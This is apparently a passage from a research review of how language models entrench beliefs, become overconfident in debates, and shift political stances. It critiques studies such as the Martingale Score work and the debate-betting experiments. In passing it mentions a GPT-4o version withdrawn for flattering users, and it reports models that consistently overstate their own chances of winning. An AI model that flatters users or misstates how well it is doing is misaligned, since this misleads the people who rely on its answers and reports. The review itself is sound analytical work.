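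The published conclusion comes from a regression that pools individual updates and estimates a single effect of debate for all domains. It gives more weight to cells with more updates or more widely spread priors, so its result can differ from a plain average of cells. It may also cover slightly different data, since the appendix lists Claude 3.5 Haiku among the tested models but the main table has no row for it. But a single effect describes debate poorly, because debate lowers the score in forecasting and raises it in paper review.

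None of the 18 forecasting cells under debate is statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it may seem. Even DeepSeek V3's score of −0.093 in one cell was not significant, so its standard error must have been nearly 0.05 or more. That is larger than the average forecasting score under chain of thought, 0.037, and a test that imprecise would usually miss an effect of that size.

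It is also unclear what M measures in a debate. The researchers assign each copy a side, so its speeches don't show what it would otherwise conclude, and only the judge's belief can change. If the judge gives a rating after each speech, its belief should rise after a speech in favour and fall after a speech against. High ratings then tend to come just before a fall, which makes M negative. Twelve of the 18 forecasting cells are negative, which is consistent with this pattern but could also be due to chance.

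The high scores in paper review need a different explanation, and one possibility is that the judge updates too slowly. If the reviews give one side much better arguments and the judge updates too little after each one, its belief will keep moving in the same direction for several speeches. M will then be positive even if neither debater is entrenched.

### What the prompts changed

He and colleagues report average scores of 0.082 under the prior-conforming prompt, 0.075 with no system prompt and 0.072 under the critical-thinking prompt. The differences between these scores are smaller than their margins of error, which range from 0.014 to 0.018. The scores are also close to the averages of the published cells when all signs are ignored. When the signs are kept, the averages are about 0.064, 0.070 and 0.066, and the prior-conforming prompt goes from the highest average to the lowest.

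In forecasting under chain of thought, the average follows the expected order, from 0.062 under the prior-conforming prompt to 0.018 under the critical-thinking prompt. But most of the benefit of the critical-thinking prompt comes from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score fell from 0.076 without a prompt to 0.007 with it. The other five models averaged 0.022 without a prompt and 0.021 with the critical-thinking prompt, and three of their scores rose slightly.

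He and colleagues suggest that training has already given these models most of what such a prompt could add. A vague instruction may also give a model nothing specific to do. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models look for a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers and learning whether each set obeyed it. Telling the models to consider counterexamples raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%. This instruction changed which tests the models ran and therefore what they learned, whereas a model that only thinks about a ChangeMyView post gets no outside feedback, however critical it tries to be.

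The results of the prior-conforming prompt give more reason to doubt the score itself. He and colleagues included this prompt partly as a check, because a measure of entrenchment should rise when a model is told to entrench. In forecasting, the score rose for five of the six models. On ChangeMyView, it rose for three and fell for three. In paper review, it fell for four, and the average dropped from 0.086 to about zero.

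One-sided reasoning can lower M if it pushes every question towards the same answer. Suppose a model argues for accepting every paper, and two papers that start at 40% and 60% both end at 80%. The paper with the lower prior rises more, so M is −1 even though the model considered only one side. Something similar may explain the significant negative scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. If so, M would miss the kind of reasoning that users should worry about.

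He and colleagues also ran some tests, with differently worded prompts, on an April 2025 version of GPT-4o before OpenAI withdrew it for flattering users too much. Without a system prompt, it scored 0.016 in forecasting and 0.070 on ChangeMyView under chain of thought, close to the 0.002 and 0.067 of the version in the main study. A model can therefore become much more sycophantic with little change in M. This makes sense because the test questions included no user opinion for it to agree with.

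### The lower scores of DeepSeek R1

In the pooled analysis, DeepSeek R1 was the only model with a significantly lower tendency to entrench than the others. Under chain of thought, the difference was largest on ChangeMyView, where R1 averaged 0.051 and the other five models averaged 0.112. In forecasting, R1 averaged 0.026, compared with 0.039 for the others, though GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick both scored lower than R1 when there was no system prompt. In forecasting debates, R1 had the highest average of any model, but none of those scores was significant.

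R1 and V3 are the most useful models to compare because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, then trained R1 at length in reasoning. R1's average on ChangeMyView is half V3's average of 0.101, which fits the idea that reasoning training teaches a model to reconsider. But He et al. warn that they did not study this kind of training systematically, and R1 is their only example.

He and colleagues do not state whether they gave the judge R1's long chain of thought or the answer that follows it, which can itself contain numbered steps or paragraphs. If the judge read only the answer, it did not see any reconsidering in the chain of thought, and a lower score would reveal little about that process. Later results on other models are mixed. *DERELAB*, a 2026 benchmark of how models revise conclusions, found less confirmation bias in Qwen3-32B when its thinking mode was on, but Jhaveri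 and colleagues found that thinking mode did not by itself make models test their guesses more critically.

### Does a higher score mean worse forecasts?

Forecasting questions eventually have outcomes, so He and colleagues could compare each cell's M with the accuracy of its forecasts. Brier scores, which are higher for less accurate forecasts, rose with the absolute value of M. On their trend line for chain of thought, a cell with an M of zero has a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and a cell with an M of 0.04 has a Brier score above 0.25. The association remained in regressions that controlled for domain, method, model or prompt.

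The average M for these cells was 0.037, so a typical cell's forecasts were about as accurate as answering 50% every time. Moving away from 50% usually makes forecasts worse when a model has almost no relevant information, but improves them when it has a good deal and its first forecasts are too close to 50%. The models in this study mostly had little relevant information, so models that forecast well might show a weaker link or none.

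Using absolute values also changes the claim. A cell with an M of −0.04 counts the same as one with +0.04, so the analysis tests whether predictable updates of either kind are associated with poor accuracy. That is a reasonable question about the martingale property, but a positive answer doesn't show that entrenchment in particular reduces accuracy.

The evidence linking entrenchment to accuracy is correlational across cells, although He et al. write in their discussion of future work that they have demonstrated causality. They assigned the prompts and the methods, so they can claim that a prompt changed M, but they did not assign M itself. The prior-conforming prompt comes closest to an experiment on accuracy. Under it, reasoning brought beliefs no closer to the truth on average. But the prompt also forbade any mention of opposing considerations, which could make forecasts worse whether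 or not the model entrenched. He et al. propose a better test, training a model to lower its M and checking whether its Brier score falls too.

They also report that, over all their data, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth. But they measured this by the plain distance between belief and outcome, which rewards overconfidence. In the earlier example, a model rates a hundred claims at 60%, and 60 prove true. Raising every forecast to 75% reduces the average distance from the outcome from 0.48 to 0.45 but worsens the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.2625. Entrenchment alone could therefore produce a small average movement towards the truth on this measure.

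He and colleagues concede that they did not show a link between M and accuracy for paper review, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the correlation as holding across all setups. They blame noise in the acceptance decisions. When two committees independently judged the same submissions to the NeurIPS conference in 2021, their decisions correlated at only 0.58. Such noise could well hide a real link, but the drift in paper review may also do little harm. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

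This matters most for ChangeMyView, where no one can measure accuracy. He and colleagues infer that scores of this size on opinion questions probably mean worse judgement there too. They base this only on the forecasting results. The paper-review results do not support it, although human judgement also decides the answer there and the scores are closer to those of ChangeMyView.

### The belief belongs to the judge

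GPT-4o supplies every prior and posterior probability in the study, so a positive M may show how strongly a text persuades GPT-4o, even if the model that wrote the text did not change its view.

Suppose a model gives one claim a probability of 80% and another 20%, and keeps those estimates throughout its reasoning. The judge starts at 60% and 40%, then moves to 70% and 30% after reading some of the reasoning. The judge's updates are +10 and −10 points for priors 20 points apart, so M is 1.0, even though the model under study never changed its estimates. This result requires only that the model lean the same way as the judge, but more strongly. Models trained on similar text probably often share leanings.

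GPT-4o's own results offer a rough test of the persuasion account, because GPT-4o was also the judge. Its own chains of thought should contain less that is new to it, so M should be lower. With no system prompt, GPT-4o had the lowest chain-of-thought score of the six models in forecasting and the second lowest, after R1, in the other two domains. This fits the persuasion account, but since GPT-4o was the only judge, its low scores could also have come from some other trait of the model.

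Measuring how much a model persuades readers is worthwhile in itself, but the result applies to users who start with roughly the judge's views. A user who initially gives a 30% chance to a claim that the model defends will probably move towards 50% and become less sure.

GPT-4o's correlations with the other raters (0.75 to 0.78 for the three other models) don't show whether M depends on the judge, because they compare levels of belief rather than updates. Calculating M separately from each judge's ratings would be a more direct check. He et al. had the data for this, since DeepSeek V3 rated more than 3,800 problems, but they report only the correlations.

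Those correlations do suggest what kind of disagreement is involved. If two judges correlate at 0.75 because each makes random errors of the same size, then errors account for a quarter of the variation in their ratings. If these errors were independent from one step to the next, the noise formula would give even a perfect reasoner an M of about −0.25. Nearly all the chain-of-thought scores are positive, so most of the disagreement probably persists through a whole chain, as one would expect if each judge had its own opinion of the claim.

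### Why opinions might score higher than forecasts

He and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects a difference between questions of fact and questions of judgement. Someone estimating whether a metro line will open on time can look up how often such projects run late, and that figure is the same whichever answer they favoured at first. A moral question usually has no such figure, so the first leaning plausibly has more influence on which considerations seem important. Paper review fits this explanation fairly well, because acceptance depends heavily on judgement even though it ends in an official decision.

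However, the domains differ in many other ways, and the study did not vary these differences one at a time. A test could ask the same model factual and moral questions about the same subject, such as whether a city will ban cars from its centre and whether it should.

The style of the text may also explain some of the gap. A model asked for a forecast may list considerations on both sides, while one asked about a contested opinion may write something more like an essay defending a thesis. The prior-conforming prompt, which instructs models to reason one-sidedly, provides some evidence for this. It doubled the average forecasting score, from 0.031 to 0.062, but raised the ChangeMyView score only from 0.100 to 0.112, as would be expected if opinion answers were already largely one-sided. But even under this prompt, forecasting stayed well below the ordinary ChangeMyView score, both on average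 and for five of the six models. One-sided text can therefore explain at most part of the gap, and it does not explain the fall in paper review.

The initial views of the judge, GPT-4o, could also produce the gap. Most of the arguments on ChangeMyView probably appear many times in its training data and in that of the model whose reasoning it judges. Both models may therefore start on the same side, in which case the reasoning moves the judge further towards that side. On events after its training data ended, the judge starts with a weaker view, and the reasoning may move it either way. The judge is also told to estimate how likely a claim is to resolve as "yes", but ChangeMyView posts never resolve, so its probabilities on these questions presumably express how far it agrees with the claim.

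Finally, measurement noise may affect the domains unequally, because it lowers M more where the priors are close together. With independent errors of 5 points, a perfect reasoner scores about −0.04 when the priors have a standard deviation of 25 points and −0.10 when it is 15. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between forecasting and ChangeMyView. Comparisons of raw scores between domains should allow for this noise, although real errors are probably less independent than assumed here, and forecasting priors are not necessarily closer together than ChangeMyView priors.

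The influence of the judge's opinions would be the easiest of these explanations to test with the existing data. The case for a real difference in reasoning would be much stronger if the gap between forecasts and opinions remained both when a different model supplied the beliefs and when the judge and the writer began on opposite sides.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison on the same three kinds of question with models from 2026. In the closest use of the score, Akke and colleagues applied their noise-corrected version to five later models, including GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. The models chose laboratory experiments and received the results. Their scores were negative, which indicates overreaction. Both the models and the task differed from those in the earlier study, so the result doesn't show that newer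 models have stopped entrenching when they reason without outside data. Akke and colleagues present their result as complementary to the earlier one.

A related test suggests that drift may not continue at a constant rate. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view. Its probabilities drift at first, violating the martingale property, and then settle. If beliefs in a chain of thought behave similarly, multiplying the effect of one step by the number of steps will overstate the total movement. The direction of the early drift also matters for entrenchment, since drift in either direction violates the martingale property.

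Confirmation bias still appears in more recent tests. In *DERELAB*, where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, the bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Unlike opinion questions, these tasks have correct answers, so researchers can identify a wrong revision without relying on the average direction of updates.

Newer studies also face the problem of reading beliefs from text. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the beliefs models state during games with an internal measure of belief. In the early rounds, updates in the internal measure were considerably closer to Bayes' rule than updates in the stated beliefs. A judge that reads only the text could therefore find a fault in the written reasoning that is smaller or absent in the computation that produces the model's next move.

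## Debates between models: confidence bets over three rounds

Researchers can use a formal debate to measure overconfidence without a judge model. Each debater estimates its chance of winning, and because only one side can win, the two estimates should add up to 100%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used this method to test ten models from 2024 and early 2025. On average, the models were overconfident at the start and became more so in each round.

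### The debates and the bets

The ten models included GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. They debated six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides and rewrote the motions so that each side had an explicit burden of proof. The two models in each debate wrote their opening speeches at the same time. In the rebuttal round they had to quote an opposing claim before answering it, and in the final round they had to weigh the main points in dispute.

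After each of its speeches, the model bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet in a private note. It had read the opponent's speeches from earlier rounds but not from the current round, so it placed its opening bet before seeing any opposing argument.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four setups. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. In one of these three, the models were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, both sides could see the bets.

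### Why the format needs no judge

If both debaters bet 80, their stated chances of winning add up to 160%, so at least one bet must be too high. Exactly half of all debaters win, so well-calibrated bets must average 50% over many debates. An average of 73% is therefore 23 points too high, whether or not the judge is biased.

Prasad and Nguyen also use a stricter version of the argument, which treats two high bets in the same debate as a logical impossibility. This would be right if both debaters had the same information, but each has just written a speech that the other hasn't read. Similarly, if two card players each see only their own card and the higher card wins, both can reasonably expect to win when each holds an 80 out of 100.

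However, even with private information, calibrated debaters can't both bet at least 75% in more than a third of debates. Suppose they do so in a fraction f of debates. Per debate held, this gives an average of 2f high bets, of which f win. Each remaining debate can add at most one winning high bet, so the best possible success rate for high bets is 1 ÷ (1 + f). Calibration requires a rate of at least 75%, so f can be no more than a third. In the debates between different models, both sides ended above 75% in 61.7% of cases, far above this limit.

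### How the bets changed

| Setup | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Rise | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 10.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 | 35.0% |
| Copies told that the odds are even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 7.1 | 0% |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 10.7 | 33.3% |

The rise from opening to closing was statistically significant in every setup. The figures of 35.0% and 33.3% for copies would be weak evidence by themselves because they are close to the limit of a third. The average closing bets of about 75% are much stronger evidence, because two copies can't both win three-quarters of their debates against each other.

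Some models differed from these averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not become more confident in debates with other models, and its average opening bet against a copy of itself was only 43%. When told that the odds were even, it opened at 36%, while GPT-4o-mini opened at 57%. The average in that setup was exactly 50.0% partly because high and low bets happened to cancel out. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that reasoning models, larger models or models with better benchmark scores were less overconfident.

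For comparison with humans, Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Meer and Wesep, in which college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average. This is close to the opening bets of models debating copies of themselves and 8 points below those of models debating other models. But the human estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for models debating other models. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that people adjust more to the circumstances of each debate. That is plausible, but careless guesses could also produce a wide spread. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether the more confident debaters won more often.

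### A rise in confidence that M would miss

These results fit a general tendency to become more confident of winning better than they fit entrenchment, in which a model extends its first view in whichever direction it leaned. Most debaters started above 50% and then moved up, which is consistent with both explanations. But the copies told that the odds were even started at 50% on average, with no overall lean to extend, and still rose by 7 points.

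The published standard deviations support this reading. Beliefs spread out when they move away from a balance point, but among the copies told that the odds were even, the standard deviation of the bets fell from 13.6 points at the opening to 9.0 at the close. The variance of the closing bets equals the variance of the opening bets, plus the variance of the updates, plus twice the covariance between opening bets and updates, so a fall this large requires a negative covariance and implies a Martingale Score of −0.28 or lower. For copies with public bets, the same calculation gives −0.11 or lower.

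By the M score, these debaters overreacted, because low bets rose more than high ones. Some of that difference may come from noise in the opening bets, which biases M downward, or from the ceiling at 100. Either way, M doesn't measure the rise that the bets share, so the average update shows the debaters' fault much more clearly.

That average also violates the martingale property. Molavi's exception, in which reasoners update correctly but meet better evidence than they expected, offers only a limited defence. A debater might have thought a strong rebuttal likely and raised its confidence when none came. But its opponent would have raised its confidence for the same reason, and the same exchange can't improve both sides' chances, so at least one of them had inaccurate expectations.

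### What a high bet means

A model could conclude that its side is wrong and still bet on winning because its opponent argued badly. The study therefore shows that models overestimate their own performance, but not that debating a policy makes them surer of their opinion about it. He and colleagues came closer to measuring that change in opinion when they calculated M for debates, although their judge model supplied the beliefs.

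Some evidence shows confidence rising in debates where models choose their own answers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and stated their confidence in an answer. A model's confidence usually rose considerably when its opponent persuaded it to change its answer, and did not fall when it defended its answer. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models debated moral dilemmas, and the probability they assigned to their chosen rating also rose by the end, whether or not they had changed their choice. The zero-sum argument doesn't apply to either case, because two models that agree can both be right. A rise might be justified, but finding out requires checking the answers.

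Assigning sides may also inflate the bets, because each model has just written several hundred words of advocacy and may stay in that role when it writes its private note. The bets were kept private to prevent bluffing, and the near-identical opening averages for private and public bets (64.1 and 63.5) suggest that bluffing mattered little. But role-playing could affect both equally. A researcher could test for it by giving the transcript to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't argued either side. If the copy's estimates for the two sides added up to about 100%, role-playing would be the likely cause of the debaters' overconfidence. That overconfidence would still matter to anyone who relies on a debater's report of how it is doing.

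The timing of the bets could also explain some of the high figures. A debater always bets just after its own speech, before the reply can expose any weaknesses. But calibrated bets would allow for the coming reply and still average 50%. The timing also doesn't explain very well why confidence rises over the debate. The opening bet follows one speech by the debater and none by the opponent, while the closing bet follows three by the debater and two by the opponent. If debaters were overconfident mainly because they ignored the missing reply, their confidence should be highest at the start and then fall.

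Prasad and Nguyen also asked the models to think of their bets as dollar amounts, which may have distorted the numbers. A bettor maximizing expected return at even odds should bet everything on a 55% chance of winning, so a bet of 80 need not express a probability of 80%. The size of the overconfidence is therefore less certain than the table suggests. But such a bettor would bet nothing if its chance of winning seemed lower than 50%, so two large bets still suggest that neither side rated its chance that low. The private notes contained a numerical estimate only 40–50% of the time. When they did, the estimate and the bet disagreed in 9.4% of cases in debates between different models and in 20.4% of cases in debates with public bets.

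The 50% baseline is correct on average across both sides, but not necessarily for any one debater. A jury of AI models judged the debates between different models, and the opposition won 71.7% of them. A debater that foresaw this should have bet about 72 when opposing a motion and 28 when proposing it. The statement that a copy had exactly even odds may therefore have been false for its side. This doesn't explain the overall overconfidence, because a bias that helps the opposition hurts the proposition by the same amount. Comparisons between individual bets and verdicts are less reliable, because the jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of cases. That level of disagreement also makes an average closing bet of 83% hard to justify.

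A debate between overconfident models may still help someone who reads both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges either followed a debate or consulted a single AI adviser. Among judges with low initial confidence, 76.7% reached the correct answer after a debate, compared with 56.4% after a consultation. Judges were generally overconfident, but less so after debates.

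### Asking a debater how it could lose

Prasad and Nguyen tried several prompts to reduce the rise in confidence. In the setups that didn't mention even odds, confidence rose by 10 or 11 points. Asking the model to consider how it could lose cut the rise to 3.05 points, and asking for a shift in perspective cut it to 5.7. Nickerson describes a similar effect in people who have to argue against their own position.

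Asking a model to explain why it might lose brings the opponent's best arguments into its reasoning, which the critical-thinking prompt used by He and colleagues does not do. That may be why asking this had more effect, although the two studies measure different things.

A smaller rise in confidence doesn't guarantee good calibration either. If two opposing debaters each go from 70% to 73%, each has risen by only 3 points, but their combined confidence is 146% instead of 100%. Even bets that average 50% may be of little use, because a model that always answers 50% satisfies the zero-sum rule without tracking who is ahead. A good remedy should therefore also make winners more confident than losers. When the copies were told that each had a 50% chance of winning, there were no longer any debates in which both sides ended above 75%, but this prompt gave them the right average in advance.

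### Copies that reinforce their majority

Many developers use debate to improve answers. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over a few rounds. The final answer is usually the most common one. No one assigns sides, so the copies can all be right or all be wrong.

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) examines how a group's first answers affect its final ones. The researchers used Fibonacci Nim, a game in which players take objects from a pile and may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. The best move can be calculated, so they could tell whether a debate had corrected an error. They sampled 20 responses from a model to estimate how often it chose each move, then ran three rounds of debate. Every move with a share above 50% before the debate had a larger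 share afterwards, whether the move was good or bad. An earlier workshop version, *When Debate Fails* (2025), calls this bias reinforcement.

Their explanation is a simple formula for two copies. Let p₀ be the initial probability of a move and pₜ its probability after t rounds:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ² + 2pₜ(1 − pₜ)p₀

The first term is the chance that both copies already choose the move. The second is the chance that only one does, multiplied by the chance that it prevails, which the formula sets equal to the move's initial popularity. A move that starts at 70% rises to 78%, 85% and then 90% over three rounds, while one that starts at 30% falls to 10%. A move that starts at 50% stays there. The formula fits the data well, with an average error of −2.5%.

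Oh and colleagues conclude that an argument's initial popularity, rather than its logic, determines how persuasive it is, but the fit doesn't establish this. In the first round, their formula gives exactly the probability that a majority of three independent answers favours the move, so copies that ignored all the arguments and followed the majority would produce the same result. The amplification also isn't purely harmful, because it helps whenever the most common first answer is right.

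The proposed remedy, DReaMAD, has two stages. The model first restates the situation and works out a general strategy, then each copy of the model writes itself a different prompt before the debate. DReaMAD reportedly raised accuracy by 9.5 points over ReAct, a standard prompting method, and the win rate by 19 points over ordinary debate. The published averages show that the 9.5 points come from the strategy stage alone, without any debate, so better first answers account for an important part of the success. The gain was 17 points for GPT-4o-mini, but a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, did not improve.

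Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found related problems in a wider range of tasks. They compared 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but the debating models kept a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Part of this difference is true almost by definition, because a group that drops a wrong framing is more likely to succeed. Stated confidence also rose more in the failed debates, by 10.49 compared with 5.54.

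Teams of identical models failed to recover from errors more often than mixed teams, which suggests that copies share blind spots. Increasing team size from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Access to outside evidence had a much larger effect. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, search reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

### Diverse answers and calibrated confidence

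Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to make debate more useful in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. Five copies of either Qwen-2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, both small models from 2024, debated mathematics, common-sense and science questions for five rounds. Ordinary debate did worse than a majority vote on the copies' first answers in 11 of 16 comparisons. On grade-school mathematics, for example, Qwen scored 84.7% after debate and 90.8% by vote.

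They explain this with a mathematical model from Choi and colleagues (2025), in which each copy treats every answer it reads as one more vote. On average, its probability for the correct answer then stays the same from round to round. This is a martingale, but here it means the debate has failed to give the copies useful information. Someone who knows the correct answer should expect informative evidence to move a rational reasoner towards it. In the metro example, checking for the safety certificate leaves the average belief at 60% across all lines but raises it to about 75% for lines that will open on time.

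This account conflicts with the formula of Oh and colleagues, in which a majority answer gains support on average. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their model reduces debate to counting and leaves out internal reasoning. The difference between games and exam questions may also matter. In both accounts, however, a group that begins with too little support for the right answer can't reach it by repeating the copies' existing answers.

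One change is to start with more varied answers, by sampling ten responses and choosing five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. On its own, the change helped unreliably, scoring below the majority vote in 5 of 16 comparisons. That is unsurprising, because selecting for variety also gives rare wrong answers more weight. In ordinary debates, the correlation between initial diversity and improvement was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama.

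The other change is to have each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to confident answers. This can help only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and in untrained models the difference is small. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), average stated confidence before debate was 99.45% for correct answers and 97.20% for incorrect ones. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness. A copy that relied on these ratings would mostly be following whichever copy had been confident in the first round.

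Earlier attempts adjusted the models' confidence scores after the models had stated them. In Lin and Hooi's *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), debates between GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model corrected 131 initial errors on a general-knowledge test without confidence scores, and between 164 and 219 with adjusted scores. On one set of mathematics problems, the number changed less, from 129 to between 116 and 133.

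Zhu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and well-calibrated confidence. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen and from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama. During training, the copies sometimes stopped discussing one another's reasoning and just gave an answer. The researchers therefore added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", though a copy can use these phrases without having considered the argument.

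With both changes, debate beat the majority vote in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points (about 2.4 on average). It also beat a version trained only to choose the best answer in 15 of the 16, so the confidence reward seems to help beyond the extra training. The comparison with voting is less fair because the debate uses ten initial responses and twenty revisions, whereas the vote uses five responses. Some of the gain might disappear if the vote used thirty.

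## Political and moral questions: when stances hold and when they move

Language models often give up a political or moral stance after another model argues against it, or after they read a long text from the other side. This seems to conflict with the ChangeMyView scores, which show models moving further towards their first opinion as they reason alone. But the designs differ, because the model chose which considerations to write about in the ChangeMyView runs, while in most of the studies below they came from another source.

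### Asking, arguing and asking again

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) put a question to six models from 2025, gave them a task, and then asked the question again.

Four of the models took part in debates and persuasion runs. Half the questions were moral dilemmas that language models wrote based on principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. One asks whether a city should let artists hold a loud street performance before it has processed their sound permit. The other half were safety queries, requests that one model answered and another refused. In a debate, two models argued for their own views over ten rounds. In a persuasion run, one model tried to change the other's mind with a single technique, such as giving relevant facts ("information") or telling stories about the people affected ("empathy").

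To test the effects of reading and research, Geng and colleagues used 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control and single-use plastics. Before answering a second time, the model either read and summarized up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing or researched the same work on the web.

| Share of stated beliefs that changed (%) | Debate | Persuasion by information | Reading | Web research |
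|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

These percentages measure only how often models switch between supporting and opposing statements, so they cannot show whether a model's view became more entrenched. A model that goes from barely supporting the street performance to fully supporting it counts as unchanged.

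A second measure, a scale from 0 to 100, can show movement in either direction. Geng and colleagues count a change as positive if it goes towards the side opposite the first answer. After debates, the average change was 29.2 points for GPT-5, 19.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, 18.0 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 13.4 for GPT-OSS-120B. So on average these models moved away from their first answers rather than becoming entrenched in them.

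A third measure is what the model would do, for example as the official who decides about the performance. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its action in 40.0% of cases after a debate, but its stated belief in only 24.9%. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because a judge model has to sort each plan into support or opposition, and plans often compromise. In one published example, the judge counted a plan as support when it allowed the performance under strict limits on volume, hours and crowd size. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

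### How selection and noise can inflate the shifts

Geng and colleagues chose dilemmas and safety queries on which two models disagreed. This gives each debate two sides, but it also favours questions that a model answers differently from one attempt to the next.

Suppose two models each answer "yes" to a dilemma 80% of the time. If either model answers twice, its two answers will differ 32% of the time, even with no argument in between. The rate is higher if we count only the cases where the two models disagreed, because in each of these one model said "yes" and the other gave its less usual answer, "no". If both answer again, the model that said "yes" switches 20% of the time and the one that said "no" switches 80% of the time, an average of 50%. Real answers are probably steadier than this, and the inflation is this large only if the answers used to select a question also served as the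 starting point. But the published percentages don't subtract answers that would have changed anyway.

Chance errors in the first answer lower M, and they also create false movement towards the other side on the 0–100 scale.

GPT-5 changed its stance more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4, a difference that noise does not readily explain. Geng and colleagues point to the safety queries, which Claude often refused. Its refusals tended to persuade the other model that a request might be harmful, so some of GPT-5's switches may only mean that it became more cautious.

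The survey questions offer a better check on noise. GPT-5 changed just 1.7% of its answers after web research, so its answers must be fairly stable, and noise doesn't explain the 13.5% it changed after reading. Persuasion explains only part of that change. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers after reading, but its net movement was 2.2 points towards conservative positions after conservative texts and 15.2 points towards progressive positions after progressive ones. If both kinds of text carry equal weight, about a third of the changed answers went against the text. The same calculation for GPT-5, with net movements of 7.2 and 1.4 points, also gives about a third. Long reading therefore seems to make answers less stable as well as move them towards the text's position.

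Geng and colleagues also hid up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. That may be right, but if the shifts came from unstable answers, they would also persist when relevant sentences were hidden. The test also used only ten questions and two models.

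### Stances that survive a change of prompt

Shorter prompts leave most stances in place. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-5, on 24 issues such as the Kashmir dispute and the role of religion in politics. They asked each question directly, then in four other ways: after a brief argument against the model's stance, after brief arguments for both sides, with the question reversed, and in the languages of the countries concerned. The translated questions covered 18 issues and seven models. They used three paraphrases of each version and took the majority answer as the model's stance. This stance was the same under every method in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

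Grok-3-mini changed its stance on 5 issues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 9 each, and Mistral-7B on 19. No method changed any model's majority answer on whether the blockade of Qatar was justified or whether Palestinians are oppressed. On Qatar, however, two models gave the opposite answer to at least one paraphrase of the direct question.

The opposing argument changed 45 of the 216 stances (21%), and arguments for both sides changed 37 (17%). If the models were weighing the arguments, a balanced pair should have had much less effect than an argument for one side. Rewording the question was also enough to change some answers. For 42 of the 216 stances, at least one of three paraphrases of the direct question gave the opposite stance. The 45 changes were in majority answers, so that count is not strictly comparable with the 42, but many of the changed stances were probably close to switching already.

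Changing the language of the question changed stances in the largest share of cases, 30 of 126. On disputes between countries with different languages, stances reversed between the two languages 36.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claims in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

A model can hold a steady stance without having reasoned well about it. Under every method, the majority answer from DeepSeek's model supported the Chinese government on Tibet, the South China Sea, artificial islands and minority rights. Alali and colleagues suggest that where a company develops a model may influence the model's political leanings.

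Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found more movement. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass test, an online questionnaire about economic and social views. Versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.2, Command R and Mistral rated the statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), then rated them again after reading an argument.

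| Average rating | First answer | After an argument for the statement | After an argument against it |
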